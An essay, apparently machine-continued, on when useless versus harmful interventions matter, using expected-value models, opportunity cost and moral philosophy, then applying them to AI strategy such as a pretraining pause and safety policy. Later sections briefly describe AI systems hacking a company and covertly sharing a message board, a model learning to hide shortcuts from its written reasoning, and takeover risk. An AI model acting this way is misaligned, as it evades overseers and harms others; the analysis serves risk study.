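Suppose a scheme costs 5 units and has a 30% chance of producing a benefit of 100 units. If it does nothing when it fails, its expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 5, or +25. If every failure instead causes extra crime that does 100 units of harm, the expected value is 30 − 70 − 5, or −45. The failure rate is 70% in both cases, so someone who knows only that rate can't tell whether the scheme is worth running.

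The truth usually lies between those extremes. If h is the share of failures that do harm and L is the average loss when they do, the expected value is 25 − 0.7 × h × L.

| Share of failures that do harm | Each loses 100 | Each loses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +25 | +25 |
| 5% | +21.5 | +7.5 |
| 10% | +18 | −10 |
| 20% | +11 | −45 |
| 50% | −10 | −150 |
| 100% | −45 | −325 |

The scheme breaks even when about 36% of failures do harm if each harmful failure loses 100, or when only 7% do if each loses 500. In the collections of trials that reviewers sorted by direction, between 3% and 11% of the unsuccessful results were significantly worse on the intended outcome. If those shares applied here, the service could go ahead when a harmful failure loses 100. If it loses 500, the break-even point is near the middle of that range, and the service would need to know far more about this scheme.

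A much-quoted failure rate for social programmes has this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?* traces it to a 2008 estimate by David Anderson, then at the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated programmes have small or no effects, and in some cases negative ones. With a 75% failure rate and the other numbers unchanged, the mentoring scheme is worth anything from +20 to −55, depending on how many of the failures do harm.

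The sociologist Peter Rossi gave a reason to expect that most of them are null. He proposed in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987) that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to estimate a net impact of zero. If he is right, some apparent harms would disappear in better studies, but so would some apparent successes. Lowering the chance of success from 30% to 10% would cut the scheme's expected value from +25 to +5, even if no failure did harm.

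### What else the money could have done

The model so far treats a useless scheme as a loss of 5 units, which is only what it costs to run. The real loss is what the same money and staff would otherwise have achieved, known as the opportunity cost. An article in Vital City, an urban policy publication, argues that a programme should spread only if its benefits exceed its costs and no other known option, such as giving people cash, has higher net benefits.

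Suppose job training would use the same resources and produce a net gain of 20. Mentoring is then worth only 5 more than training, even if it never does harm. If each harmful failure loses 100, the service should switch to training once more than 7% of failures do harm, instead of 36%. Counting the forgone gain from training also reduces the ratio between the losses from harmful and useless failures. Without it, a harmful failure loses 21 times as much as a useless one (105 against 5), but the ratio falls to five when the forgone 20 is added to both losses (125 against 25).

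In health care, the forgone benefits can be large. *Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions*, a study of Malawi, reports opportunity-cost estimates of $3 to $116 per disability-adjusted life year averted, where each such year equals one lost year of healthy life. At those rates, a useless programme that takes $1 million from Malawi's health budget deprives other patients of at least 8,600 years of healthy life, and perhaps more than 300,000. A study of the programme's participants would miss these losses, because they fall on people who never took part.

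How much waste matters depends on how good the alternatives are and whether the money or staff would have gone to them. If a charity's donors would otherwise have bought concert tickets, a useless project has a low opportunity cost. But if the project takes the only team able to run a much better one, the lost benefit can exceed the direct harm done by a mildly harmful project.

### Time, scale and second chances

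Useless and harmful schemes both cost more the longer they run. If the figures above are annual, a useless scheme that runs for five years costs the service as much as a harmful one stopped after one year. Harm is therefore not always the more expensive mistake, especially when it is easier to notice than the waste.

Neither wasted nor harmful effort is sure to be discovered. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a paper on how health services should assess new technology, describes early adoption as a "research killer". Once a treatment is in general use, companies have less reason to pay for further evidence. It also becomes harder to justify giving some patients something else, as the CAST investigators found when they tried to recruit.

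Expanding a scheme increases its expected gain or loss but doesn't necessarily change the decision about whether to adopt it. If 50 probation services adopt the mentoring scheme and it works the same way everywhere, an expected value of +11 becomes +550, and one of −10 becomes −500. But the cost of finding out which is right need not grow, because one good study could inform all 50 services.

The last complication is that the service can stop paying mentors next year but can't undo the crimes. Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* considers a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming, without yet knowing how valuable the forest is. Preserving it throughout is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting to find out and then clearing it is worth 140.

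If the two cases are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the government can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. Between preserving the forest forever and clearing it now, clearing would be better if it were worth more than 190. When the government can also wait, clearing now has to be worth more than 230, because the government could no longer act on what it learns.

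This argument for caution has two limits, both acknowledged in the OECD chapter. Delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved. Waiting can also do irreversible damage, as when a government postpones action on climate change to avoid spending money it can't recover. The extra value of waiting may be modest too. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

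### When a pilot is worth its price

A pilot is useful only if its result could change the decision. The expected value of information is how much having it improves the decision's outcome, on average. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains that a study is worth doing if this value, added up over everyone the decision will affect, exceeds the study's cost.

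Suppose a pilot could show with certainty whether the mentoring scheme would succeed, do nothing or do harm. The service would then run the scheme only in the 30% of cases where it succeeds, for an expected value of 0.3 × 95, or 28.5, before paying for the pilot. Without a pilot, it would run the scheme only if the expected value were positive. The most the service should pay for the pilot is the difference between the expected values with and without it, shown here for harmful failures that each lose 100.

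| Share of failures that do harm | Best result without a pilot | Most a perfect pilot is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +25 (run the scheme) | 3.5 |
| 10% | +18 (run the scheme) | 10.5 |
| 20% | +11 (run the scheme) | 17.5 |
| 36% | 0 (either) | 28.5 |
| 100% | 0 (do nothing) | 28.5 |

The pilot can save no more than the cost of running a useless scheme if failures never do harm, but it can be worth up to eight times as much if they might. At a cost of 10 units, it is worth running only if more than about 9% of failures do harm.

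If the chance of success were below about 11%, the 10-unit pilot would cost more than it could be expected to gain, and the service should reject the scheme without testing it. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a general model of this kind, in which a decision-maker adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gathers more information in between.

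Real pilots can also give wrong results, and how much they help depends on how the service uses them. Suppose that 20% of failures do harm, that a successful scheme lowers reoffending by 5 points, and that a harmful one raises it by 5 points. A pilot of a harmful scheme with 500 people in each group would show a statistically significant rise only 36% of the time. If the service cancels the scheme only after such a finding, the pilot adds about 5 units to the expected value. If it cancels whenever the estimate shows any rise, significant or not, the pilot adds about 14. The second rule stops about 95% of harmful schemes and half of useless ones, but also 5% of good ones. A pilot's result can therefore be well worth having even when it isn't statistically significant.

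Whether research is worth its cost often depends on how many people the decision affects. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* estimates that resolving all uncertainty about a health programme for new students would be worth £39 per person, or £18.3 million for everyone who started university in the UK in one year. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examines a way of repairing complex aneurysms of the aorta, the body's main artery. Resolving all uncertainty about that repair was worth only about £11 million, because few patients need the operation. A large, long trial would have cost too much, but most of the uncertainty was about deaths around the time of surgery, which a trial with short follow-up might resolve.

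Patients can also lose healthy years while they wait for research. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025) give an invented example in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*. A new drug probably cures 65% of patients and the existing treatment 55%. A cure gives ten years of good health, and 500 patients a year need treatment. A further trial would take two years and reduce the risk of choosing the wrong drug. They calculate that the trial would gain 435.5 healthy years over the decade in which doctors use the drug and lose 127.4 through delay, so regulators should wait for the results.

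That answer depends on whether the patients can still be cured after the trial. The figure of 127.4 includes only the health they lose during the two years. If a later cure would come too late, the 900 patients who go without the new drug would lose an average of about 0.88 years, or about 790 years in total. Patients would then lose more from the delay than the research gained, so irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait.

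A middle course is to adopt a treatment while collecting more data, or to offer it only within a study. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* recommends considering the second option when adoption would involve large unrecoverable costs, be hard to reverse, or make further research difficult. Studies also have opportunity costs. In *In Global Health Research, Is It Legitimate To Stop Clinical Trials Early*, Lavery and Buchanan disagree about whether a trial should stop so that its money and staff can go to a more promising treatment. Lavery argues that failing to move them leads to the deaths of poor people, while Buchanan calls the proposal infeasible and unethical.

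Pilots are least informative about harms that appear late, as they did in Tennessee's pre-K programme, and harms that are rare. If a scheme has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster in each city that adopts it, a pilot in one city will almost certainly not reveal the danger.

### Could the worst be as extreme as the best?

*Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) makes an argument about rare, extreme losses in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping that do the most good. Much of the movement's appeal depends on the claim that the best interventions are orders of magnitude better than average ones. In statistical terms, the distribution has a heavy right tail, which means that extremely good results are much more common than a normal distribution would imply. A famous example is the eradication of smallpox, which the philosopher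 Toby Ord estimates cost roughly $25 for each life saved.

Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons for believing in a heavy right tail also support a heavy left tail, in which some interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than ineffective or moderately harmful ones. Those who believe in the right tail cite extreme examples, data on many interventions, and the lack of an efficient market to direct money to the best projects. But history also contains extreme examples of harm, and an inefficient market doesn't reliably weed out bad projects.

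A heavy left tail could easily change the decision about mentoring. Suppose 10% of failures do harm. If each harmful scheme loses 100, the expected value of a scheme is +18. If one in ten of the harmful schemes loses 5,000 instead, the expected value falls to about −16, even though only seven schemes in 1,000 end that badly. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a whole class of interventions can do net harm even if almost every member of it does good. Preventing someone else's disastrous project may also be among the most valuable things an altruist can do. Backing long shots is attractive when the most a funder can lose is its stake, but it becomes much riskier when the losses can be far larger.

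But the conclusion about mentoring assumes that no success is extremely large. If one success in ten is also worth 5,000, the expected value rises from −16 to about +131, because successes are more common than harmful failures. When both benefits and harms have heavy tails, the decision depends mostly on which extreme is more likely, and a handful of past cases is too few to show which.

#### What the data show

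The best direct evidence is a collection of cost-benefit estimates for about 370 US social policies, analysed in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). About 70 of the policies (19%) appeared to make people worse off overall.

| Benefit or loss per dollar spent | Policies with net benefits | Policies with net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | −0.8 |
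| Mean | 22 | −8 |
| Mean of the most extreme 2.5% | 360 | −140 |

Harm has a heavy tail, with the most extreme policies about 170 times as bad as the median harmful one, but the tail of benefits is larger. If every policy had the same budget, the losses would cancel about 9% of the gains. The figure of −140 comes from only about two policies (2.5% of 70 is 1.75), so it is weak evidence of how bad the worst could be.

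These data probably exaggerate both tails, because the most extreme estimates are likely to contain the largest errors. When researchers studied insecticide-treated bednets more closely, for instance, the estimated benefit per dollar fell to about a fifteenth of the original figure, although bednets remained among the best options. Very low costs can also produce extreme ratios. A leaflet that does only slight harm may look terrible per dollar because it costs almost nothing.

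Other problems with the data have the opposite effect. As 80,000 Hours points out, the collection includes few unpromising interventions, because researchers rarely test them. It also leaves out much lobbying, advocacy and research funding, whose effects are hard to measure. These may include some of the best and worst interventions.

Even if the tails are real, people may not have been able to predict them. 80,000 Hours compares this to a lottery, where the payoffs differ enormously although every ticket had the same value before the draw. The same is true of losses. If nobody can tell in advance which projects will be disasters, a heavy left tail is a reason to avoid the whole class of projects or limit the size of each bet, but it doesn't help anyone choose within the class.

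#### The theoretical arguments

*Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* offers a different explanation of the right tail. People look for effective interventions and gradually abandon those that don't work, so the interventions we observe can have a heavy right tail even if the full range of possible ones does not. This weakens the analogy Kokotajlo and Oprea rely on, because few altruists search for the most harmful project. Their case is stronger where people are slow to abandon failures or where nobody measures the results.

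Kokotajlo and Oprea also give three new arguments. The first is that someone who takes on an important project may crowd out a more competent person, and if the project then fails, the loss is as large as the success would have been. This shows that large losses are possible wherever large gains are, but not how likely they are, and Kokotajlo and Oprea allow that backfiring may be less likely than success. If a project has a 10% chance of producing a gain of 10,000 that nobody else would have achieved and a 5% chance of preventing a gain of the same size, it is still worth 500 on average.

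The second argument is that effectiveness depends on many factors multiplied together, such as the number of people reached, the share who respond and the benefit to each. Products of many independent factors tend to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy right tail. A lognormal distribution contains no negative values, so multiplication explains why effects differ so much in size but not why some are harmful. The distribution can have a left tail of harmful effects only if at least one factor can be negative. For example, mentoring might reach thousands of people and change their behaviour a great deal, but for the worse. Its wide reach and strong influence would then increase the harm.

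The third argument is about the burden of proof. Before an intervention has been researched, our uncertainty about its effect should span many orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to do the research, including research into what could go badly wrong, but it isn't evidence of how often disasters happen. If we are equally unsure about huge benefits and huge harms, we have no reason yet to expect either.

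The case for a heavy left tail is reasonable, but it does not show that harm is as common as benefit or as large in total. It is strongest for projects that could affect very many people, can't be reversed and give little feedback, because if such a project turned out to be harmful, it would do the most damage before anyone corrected it.

### Is causing a loss worse than failing to prevent one?

In the expected-value model, a loss of 100 exactly cancels a gain of 100. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, generally accept this if the two matter equally to the people affected. Most other moral philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On their view, a probation service that causes 100 crimes acts worse than one that spends its budget on a useless scheme and so fails to prevent 100.

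The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the cousin already unconscious under the water and lets the child die. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Frances Kamm doubts that the cases are equivalent. She thinks that if killing one of the two men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan objects to the inference because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may matter in others. Warren Quinn argues that the distinction concerns justification rather than blame. He holds that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped, so harming them requires a stronger reason. But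 he thinks an unjustified failure to help can be just as bad as an unjustified harm.

Critics also suggest a psychological explanation, which is that we condemn doing harm because it looks like a loss, whereas failing to help looks like a missed gain, and a change of wording can turn one into the other. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred the certain option. When they described the same certain option as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it.

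Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five people to hospital for an antidote that will save their lives, and can arrive in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Most people think this would be wrong, even though it would save four more lives than stopping. If so, framing can't be the whole explanation.

A simple way to include this view in the model is to give harm extra weight. If a harmful failure loses 100 and the service counts each unit of harm five times, the failure counts as a loss of 500, and the break-even share falls from 36% to 7%. But extra weight captures only part of the disagreement, because Quinn's rights limit how we may treat people, and a large enough total benefit to others would not necessarily justify violating them.

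Who bears the risk therefore matters as well as how large it is. If the people whom mentoring may harm are also those most likely to benefit, and they volunteer after being told honestly about the risks, the two sides will often agree. They are more likely to disagree about a policing tactic that makes most residents safer by exposing a few to serious harm.

Opportunity cost can also make wasted effort hard to distinguish from harmful effort. A health service that spends money on a useless programme instead of a useful new treatment has failed to help, but one that closes an existing clinic to pay for the programme has removed a protection patients relied on. In experiments by Christian Barry and colleagues, people treated removing a barrier to harm as a separate category, neither doing harm nor merely allowing it.

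Taken too far, the principle that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it seems to require us to do as little as possible. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that anything we do now may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Our actions are just as likely to cause unforeseeable benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill hold that doing good has no matching special importance, so the benefits don't cancel the extra weight of the harms (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

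Charlotte Unruh replies that if an action doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, judging by what people could know beforehand, the stricter standard for doing harm does not apply to it, even if somebody eventually suffers. This would excuse the probation service if a chance meeting at a mentoring session led to a crime decades later, but not if the service had ignored good evidence that group meetings introduce people to new accomplices.

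## Wasted and counterproductive efforts in AI strategy

AI strategy is the set of choices that companies, governments and charities make to reduce the risks of advanced AI. People who work on it usually can't run a pilot before committing money, the way the probation service could. Many of them want to prevent a catastrophe that would happen once or not at all, so they can't compare a world that had their safeguard with one that didn't. They have to rely on simulations, arguments about cause and effect, and a few experiments with AI systems. They can't use the rates of harm in medical and crime prevention trials to estimate how often their own interventions do harm, because those trials tested other interventions on other outcomes.

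### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

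In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and considers this a slight underestimate. The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's researchers will keep using their existing models during the delay, so they lose only the extra speed that a new model would have given them.

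A much simpler calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Let s be how many times faster researchers work with the new model than with the old one. Then:

days lost = days the new model is late × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 10% faster, getting it 42 days late sets research back about 4 days. If it doubles the speed of research, the setback is 21 days. A setback of 2 to 3 days corresponds to a speed-up of 5–8%. Companies also improve their models without new pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed this among the weaknesses of a proposal to limit pretraining.

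Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

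| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

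In this model, a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by more than twice its length, while the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by less than a tenth of its length. The wait applies to every new model, so the lost time adds up, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. The estimates for the waits assume that companies follow the rule throughout, which Anthropic has not promised to do.

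Whether 2 to 3 days is negligible depends on the smallest delay that matters. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier hope that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two", and 3 days is less than 1% of a year. But a simulation can only predict that an effect is negligible, not demonstrate it, and the inputs are also uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

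Anthropic's pretraining delay could have no effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if one of the others builds it first, Anthropic's schedule won't have changed the date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

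The delay could still be very useful, because postponing dangerous capabilities was not its main purpose. Even if no milestone is postponed, the benefit could be large if Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its weights or to fix a serious flaw in how it aligns its models. Lifland's estimate does not cover these improvements in security and alignment.

A six-week delay in training could also do harm. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period that would not delay training, partly because delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods while no new model is in training, so the next model may be a larger jump, and people get less practice with the systems in between. Six weeks is probably too short to create much of an overhang, but a less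 careful company might take the lead in that time, or legislators might conclude that AI companies can regulate themselves.

### Speeding up AI capabilities

Some people worry that AI safety work makes more capable AI arrive sooner. Suppose researchers find a way to make a model more reliable. Customers will pay more for it, the company will attract investment and staff, and its competitors will spend more to keep up. Dangerous systems then arrive earlier, leaving less time to solve the remaining problems. Critics have said this about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. They also point out that concern about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

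Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, applies the argument to Anthropic. The company calls its strategy a "Race to the Top": it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and thereby induces other companies to do the same. Amodei replies that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As evidence that good practices spread, he says that companies almost always become more interested in a practice when someone who turned them down for Anthropic cites it as the reason. Mowshowitz accepts that this usually does good, but points out that a company could set the same example from second place.

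This exchange doesn't settle whether Anthropic has done net harm, because nobody can observe how quickly its competitors would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

Wei Dai makes a narrower argument, which appears in DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, a collection of recent discussions of how AI safety work can backfire. Some safety problems are easy for company leaders and officials to understand, so they won't release a system until those problems are solved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may release a system without noticing them. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

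The argument depends on whether leaders wait for the obvious problems to be solved. If they would release the system anyway, solving one of those problems makes the system safer without changing the release date. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that they wait, at least occasionally. The company postponed pretraining until it could meet a higher standard of alignment and security, so anyone who helps it meet that standard may also make the next model arrive sooner.

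Safety work that brings a release forward can still reduce risk overall. Suppose a fix removes 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk and brings the release forward by two months. If researchers would have removed another 0.2 points in each of those months, the fix still lowers the risk by 0.6 points overall. If they would have removed 0.8 points a month, it raises the risk by 0.6 points. To tell which is closer to the truth, we would need to know whether the company was actually waiting for the fix and how much risk researchers would have removed in the extra time.

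Much of this work may do little good or harm. AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their models from causing scandals and lawsuits, so they would eventually pay for some safety research themselves. A charity that pays for the same research changes little, except that the company might spend the money it saves on capabilities, which would do a small amount of harm.

### False reassurance

A safeguard that does nothing can still cause harm if people believe it works. Suppose a company's new model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident if anyone can use it, but only a 2% chance if the company restricts it to supervised users. Without a safety test, the company would keep the restrictions. Instead, it runs a test that can't detect the problem, the model passes, and the company lifts the restrictions, which raises the risk of an accident by 8 percentage points.

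Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, describes two ways AI safety research could be counterproductive in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with Rob Wiblin. Researchers might develop a technique for detecting whether an AI is scheming against its users. The technique might work well enough to make people overestimate how much of the problem they have solved. Or it might attract so much interest that people drop another approach that would have worked.

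Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar from a popular proposal for regulating AI. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that it won't cause harm or escape human control, using an argument called a safety case. If the auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to stop development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and development would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

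Westover supports this prediction with reasons rather than examples of auditors approving dangerous models. The reasons are plausible, but weak audits can still catch careless mistakes, and critics can attack an argument that a company has to write down. Lifland, from the same group, supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The disagreement is mostly about whether such checks should decide how fast companies may proceed.

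Whether a useless safeguard does harm depends on what people do because they trust it. If a company keeps all its other precautions, the safeguard wastes only the time and money spent running it. If the company removes restrictions, cuts its security budget or persuades a legislature to drop a stronger rule, the safeguard has made things worse. Outsiders could check some of this by comparing a company's precautions before and after its models pass a new test. They would learn more if companies said in advance what they would do without the test.

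### Badly designed or polarising policy

A policy can reduce one danger by increasing another. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that people who worry about AI catastrophes often prefer to have only a few companies at the frontier, because they can coordinate more easily and are easier to regulate. But this could leave a very powerful technology in the hands of a very small group, which Toner says has historically turned out badly.

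Wiblin adds that well-informed estimates of how likely humans are to lose control of AI range from one in 1,000 to one in two. People who agree about what a policy does can therefore disagree about whether it is harmful. Suppose a licensing law would halve the risk of losing control but raise the chance that a small group seizes power by 2 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% should expect the law to cut it by 25 points, which easily justifies the extra 2. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should expect a cut of 0.05 points, and so should think the law makes a catastrophe more likely.

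Karnofsky thinks that nearly any policy either centralises or decentralises power, and so has a close to 50% chance of doing harm. Even giving a government the option to act carries this risk, since nobody knows who will be in office when it uses that option. Advocacy can also backfire when a campaigner annoys an official, who then opposes the whole cause. Karnofsky has heard many such stories, and thinks the danger is greater in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, some coalition usually wants the opposite of whatever a campaigner proposes.

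Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that people worry far too much about regulating AI badly. Grace argues that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that a badly designed rule would usually slow AI down by accident, which is the safer mistake. Grace also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous. The argument about regulation is a good answer to people who fear lost profits or a few years' delay, but a weaker one to Toner's concern, because a rule may concentrate power without slowing AI down.

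Some people think that slowing down is a serious harm. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump, and perhaps to a future without superintelligence. On this view, that would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace thinks people are unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting such a promising technology.

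Another common objection is that rules in one country would only help its rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. This makes a US slowdown less likely to backfire, but it doesn't show how much Chinese companies would slow down. If they lost less time than US companies, the US lead would still shrink.

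Researchers could measure some of these effects. They could randomly assign people to see different campaign messages and then ask whether they support AI safety laws. If support falls, the message has done harm, and if it barely changes, the campaign has only wasted money. They can't randomise national laws, but they could compare how quickly regulated and unregulated developers progress after a law takes effect. Neither method would show whether a shift of power would turn out badly decades later.

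### Preventing the accidents that would have warned people

Safety work can do harm by succeeding too early. When AI systems visibly misbehave, companies and governments worry more and put more effort into safety. This reduces incidents, and people then worry less. If safety effort rises and falls in this way, like heating controlled by a thermostat, a charity that prevents some incidents may only be replacing work that companies would have done after the next incident. Its net effect would then be close to zero.

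The effect becomes negative if the charity's work prevents a large but survivable accident that would have led to a strong law or an international treaty. Supporters of this argument would rather let problems show while AI systems are too weak to take over even without safeguards. Once a system could take over if unrestrained, they want the strictest possible control measures, which limit what an AI can do even if it is trying to cause damage. They also accept research whose benefits will come much later, because it doesn't hide today's problems.

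There is some evidence that accidents change people's minds. In 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes many people becoming far more alarmed as details emerged, including that the models had been sharing what amounted to a message board for months. But alarm alone doesn't establish the harm, which occurs only if a larger accident would have produced a good law. Governments might instead pass a bad one or lose interest.

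The argument also depends on people knowing roughly how dangerous current systems are, so that they can introduce control measures in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If that is possible, it would be reckless to hold back control measures in the hope of a useful accident, especially since companies need practice to make these measures work. Leaving problems alone may not produce a large accident that serves as a warning, because small incidents could prompt companies to fix the problems first. If such an accident did happen, its victims would have a strong complaint against anyone who had deliberately failed to prevent it.

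Publishing incidents avoids much of this dilemma. If a safeguard stops an AI system from breaking into another company and the system's developer reveals the attempt, officials get the warning without the damage. Amodei wants the law to require companies to disclose serious incidents, and Lifland supports this. A foiled attempt may frighten people less than a successful one, but the safeguard would cause complacency only if the developer kept the attempt secret.

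### Testing safety methods directly

Researchers can run experiments on some safety methods, even if they can't test a whole strategy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents sometimes behave less safely than a single agent that uses the same model. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own role, so none took responsibility for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable way to bring the teams back to the behaviour of a single agent was to put one agent in charge of safety and have a central coordinator write a document of safety requirements.

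A company that chose a less reliable remedy would probably end up with less safe teams, even if the remedy itself did no harm. The experiments were valuable because they found a better remedy while it was still easy to switch.

A method can also backfire while its measured results improve. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, and the model learns to take the same shortcuts without mentioning them. Mentions of shortcuts would fall, but the reasoning would become a worse guide to what the model was doing.

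### Barely better than even

Karnofsky doubts that anyone can be confident of doing good through AI safety work. Wiblin asked whether a well-chosen project could be at least 60% likely to have a positive effect, rather than a neutral or harmful one, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky said they were "worse than 51/49" and would get closer to even as people discover more considerations. For example, work that reduces the risk of AI systems taking over may increase the risk of the wrong people taking over.

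These odds are easy to misreport. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, opens by saying that Karnofsky thinks there is a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. This is labeled a paraphrase, but Wiblin's question had grouped neutral results with harmful ones, so the 49% included the chance of no effect. Later in the conversation, the two men seem to have switched to the chance that a project helps if it has any effect. Wiblin, not Karnofsky, said that almost all of this work will probably not matter in the end. If 90% of projects make no difference and the other 10% are split 51 to 49 between help and harm, 4.9% of all projects do harm.

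Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole long-term future, over billions of years. For more modest goals, he agrees that odds of 60 to 40 are more reasonable. He also thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, although uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms makes its advantage over other causes smaller than many of his colleagues believe.

When a project is almost as likely to do harm as good, its expected value is very sensitive to the size of the possible gain and loss. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of a gain of 100 and a 49% chance of a loss. If the loss is also 100, the project is worth +2 on average. If the loss is 105, it is worth about −0.5. A 5% change in the loss is therefore enough to make the project harmful on average, and nobody can estimate the long-term effects of AI research that precisely.

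Wiblin objected that if every kind of safety work doubled in size, the total effect would surely be more than 51% likely to be good. Karnofsky agreed, because the mistakes of many separate projects partly cancel. If 100 independent projects each have a 51% chance of helping, the chance that most of them help is about 54%. It rises to about 73% with 1,000 projects and about 98% with 10,000. But AI safety projects are not independent. If keeping AI under human control turns out to help a dictator, thousands of projects could do harm for the same reason, and adding more of them would not make the total effect more likely to be good.

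### Can anyone do the sums?

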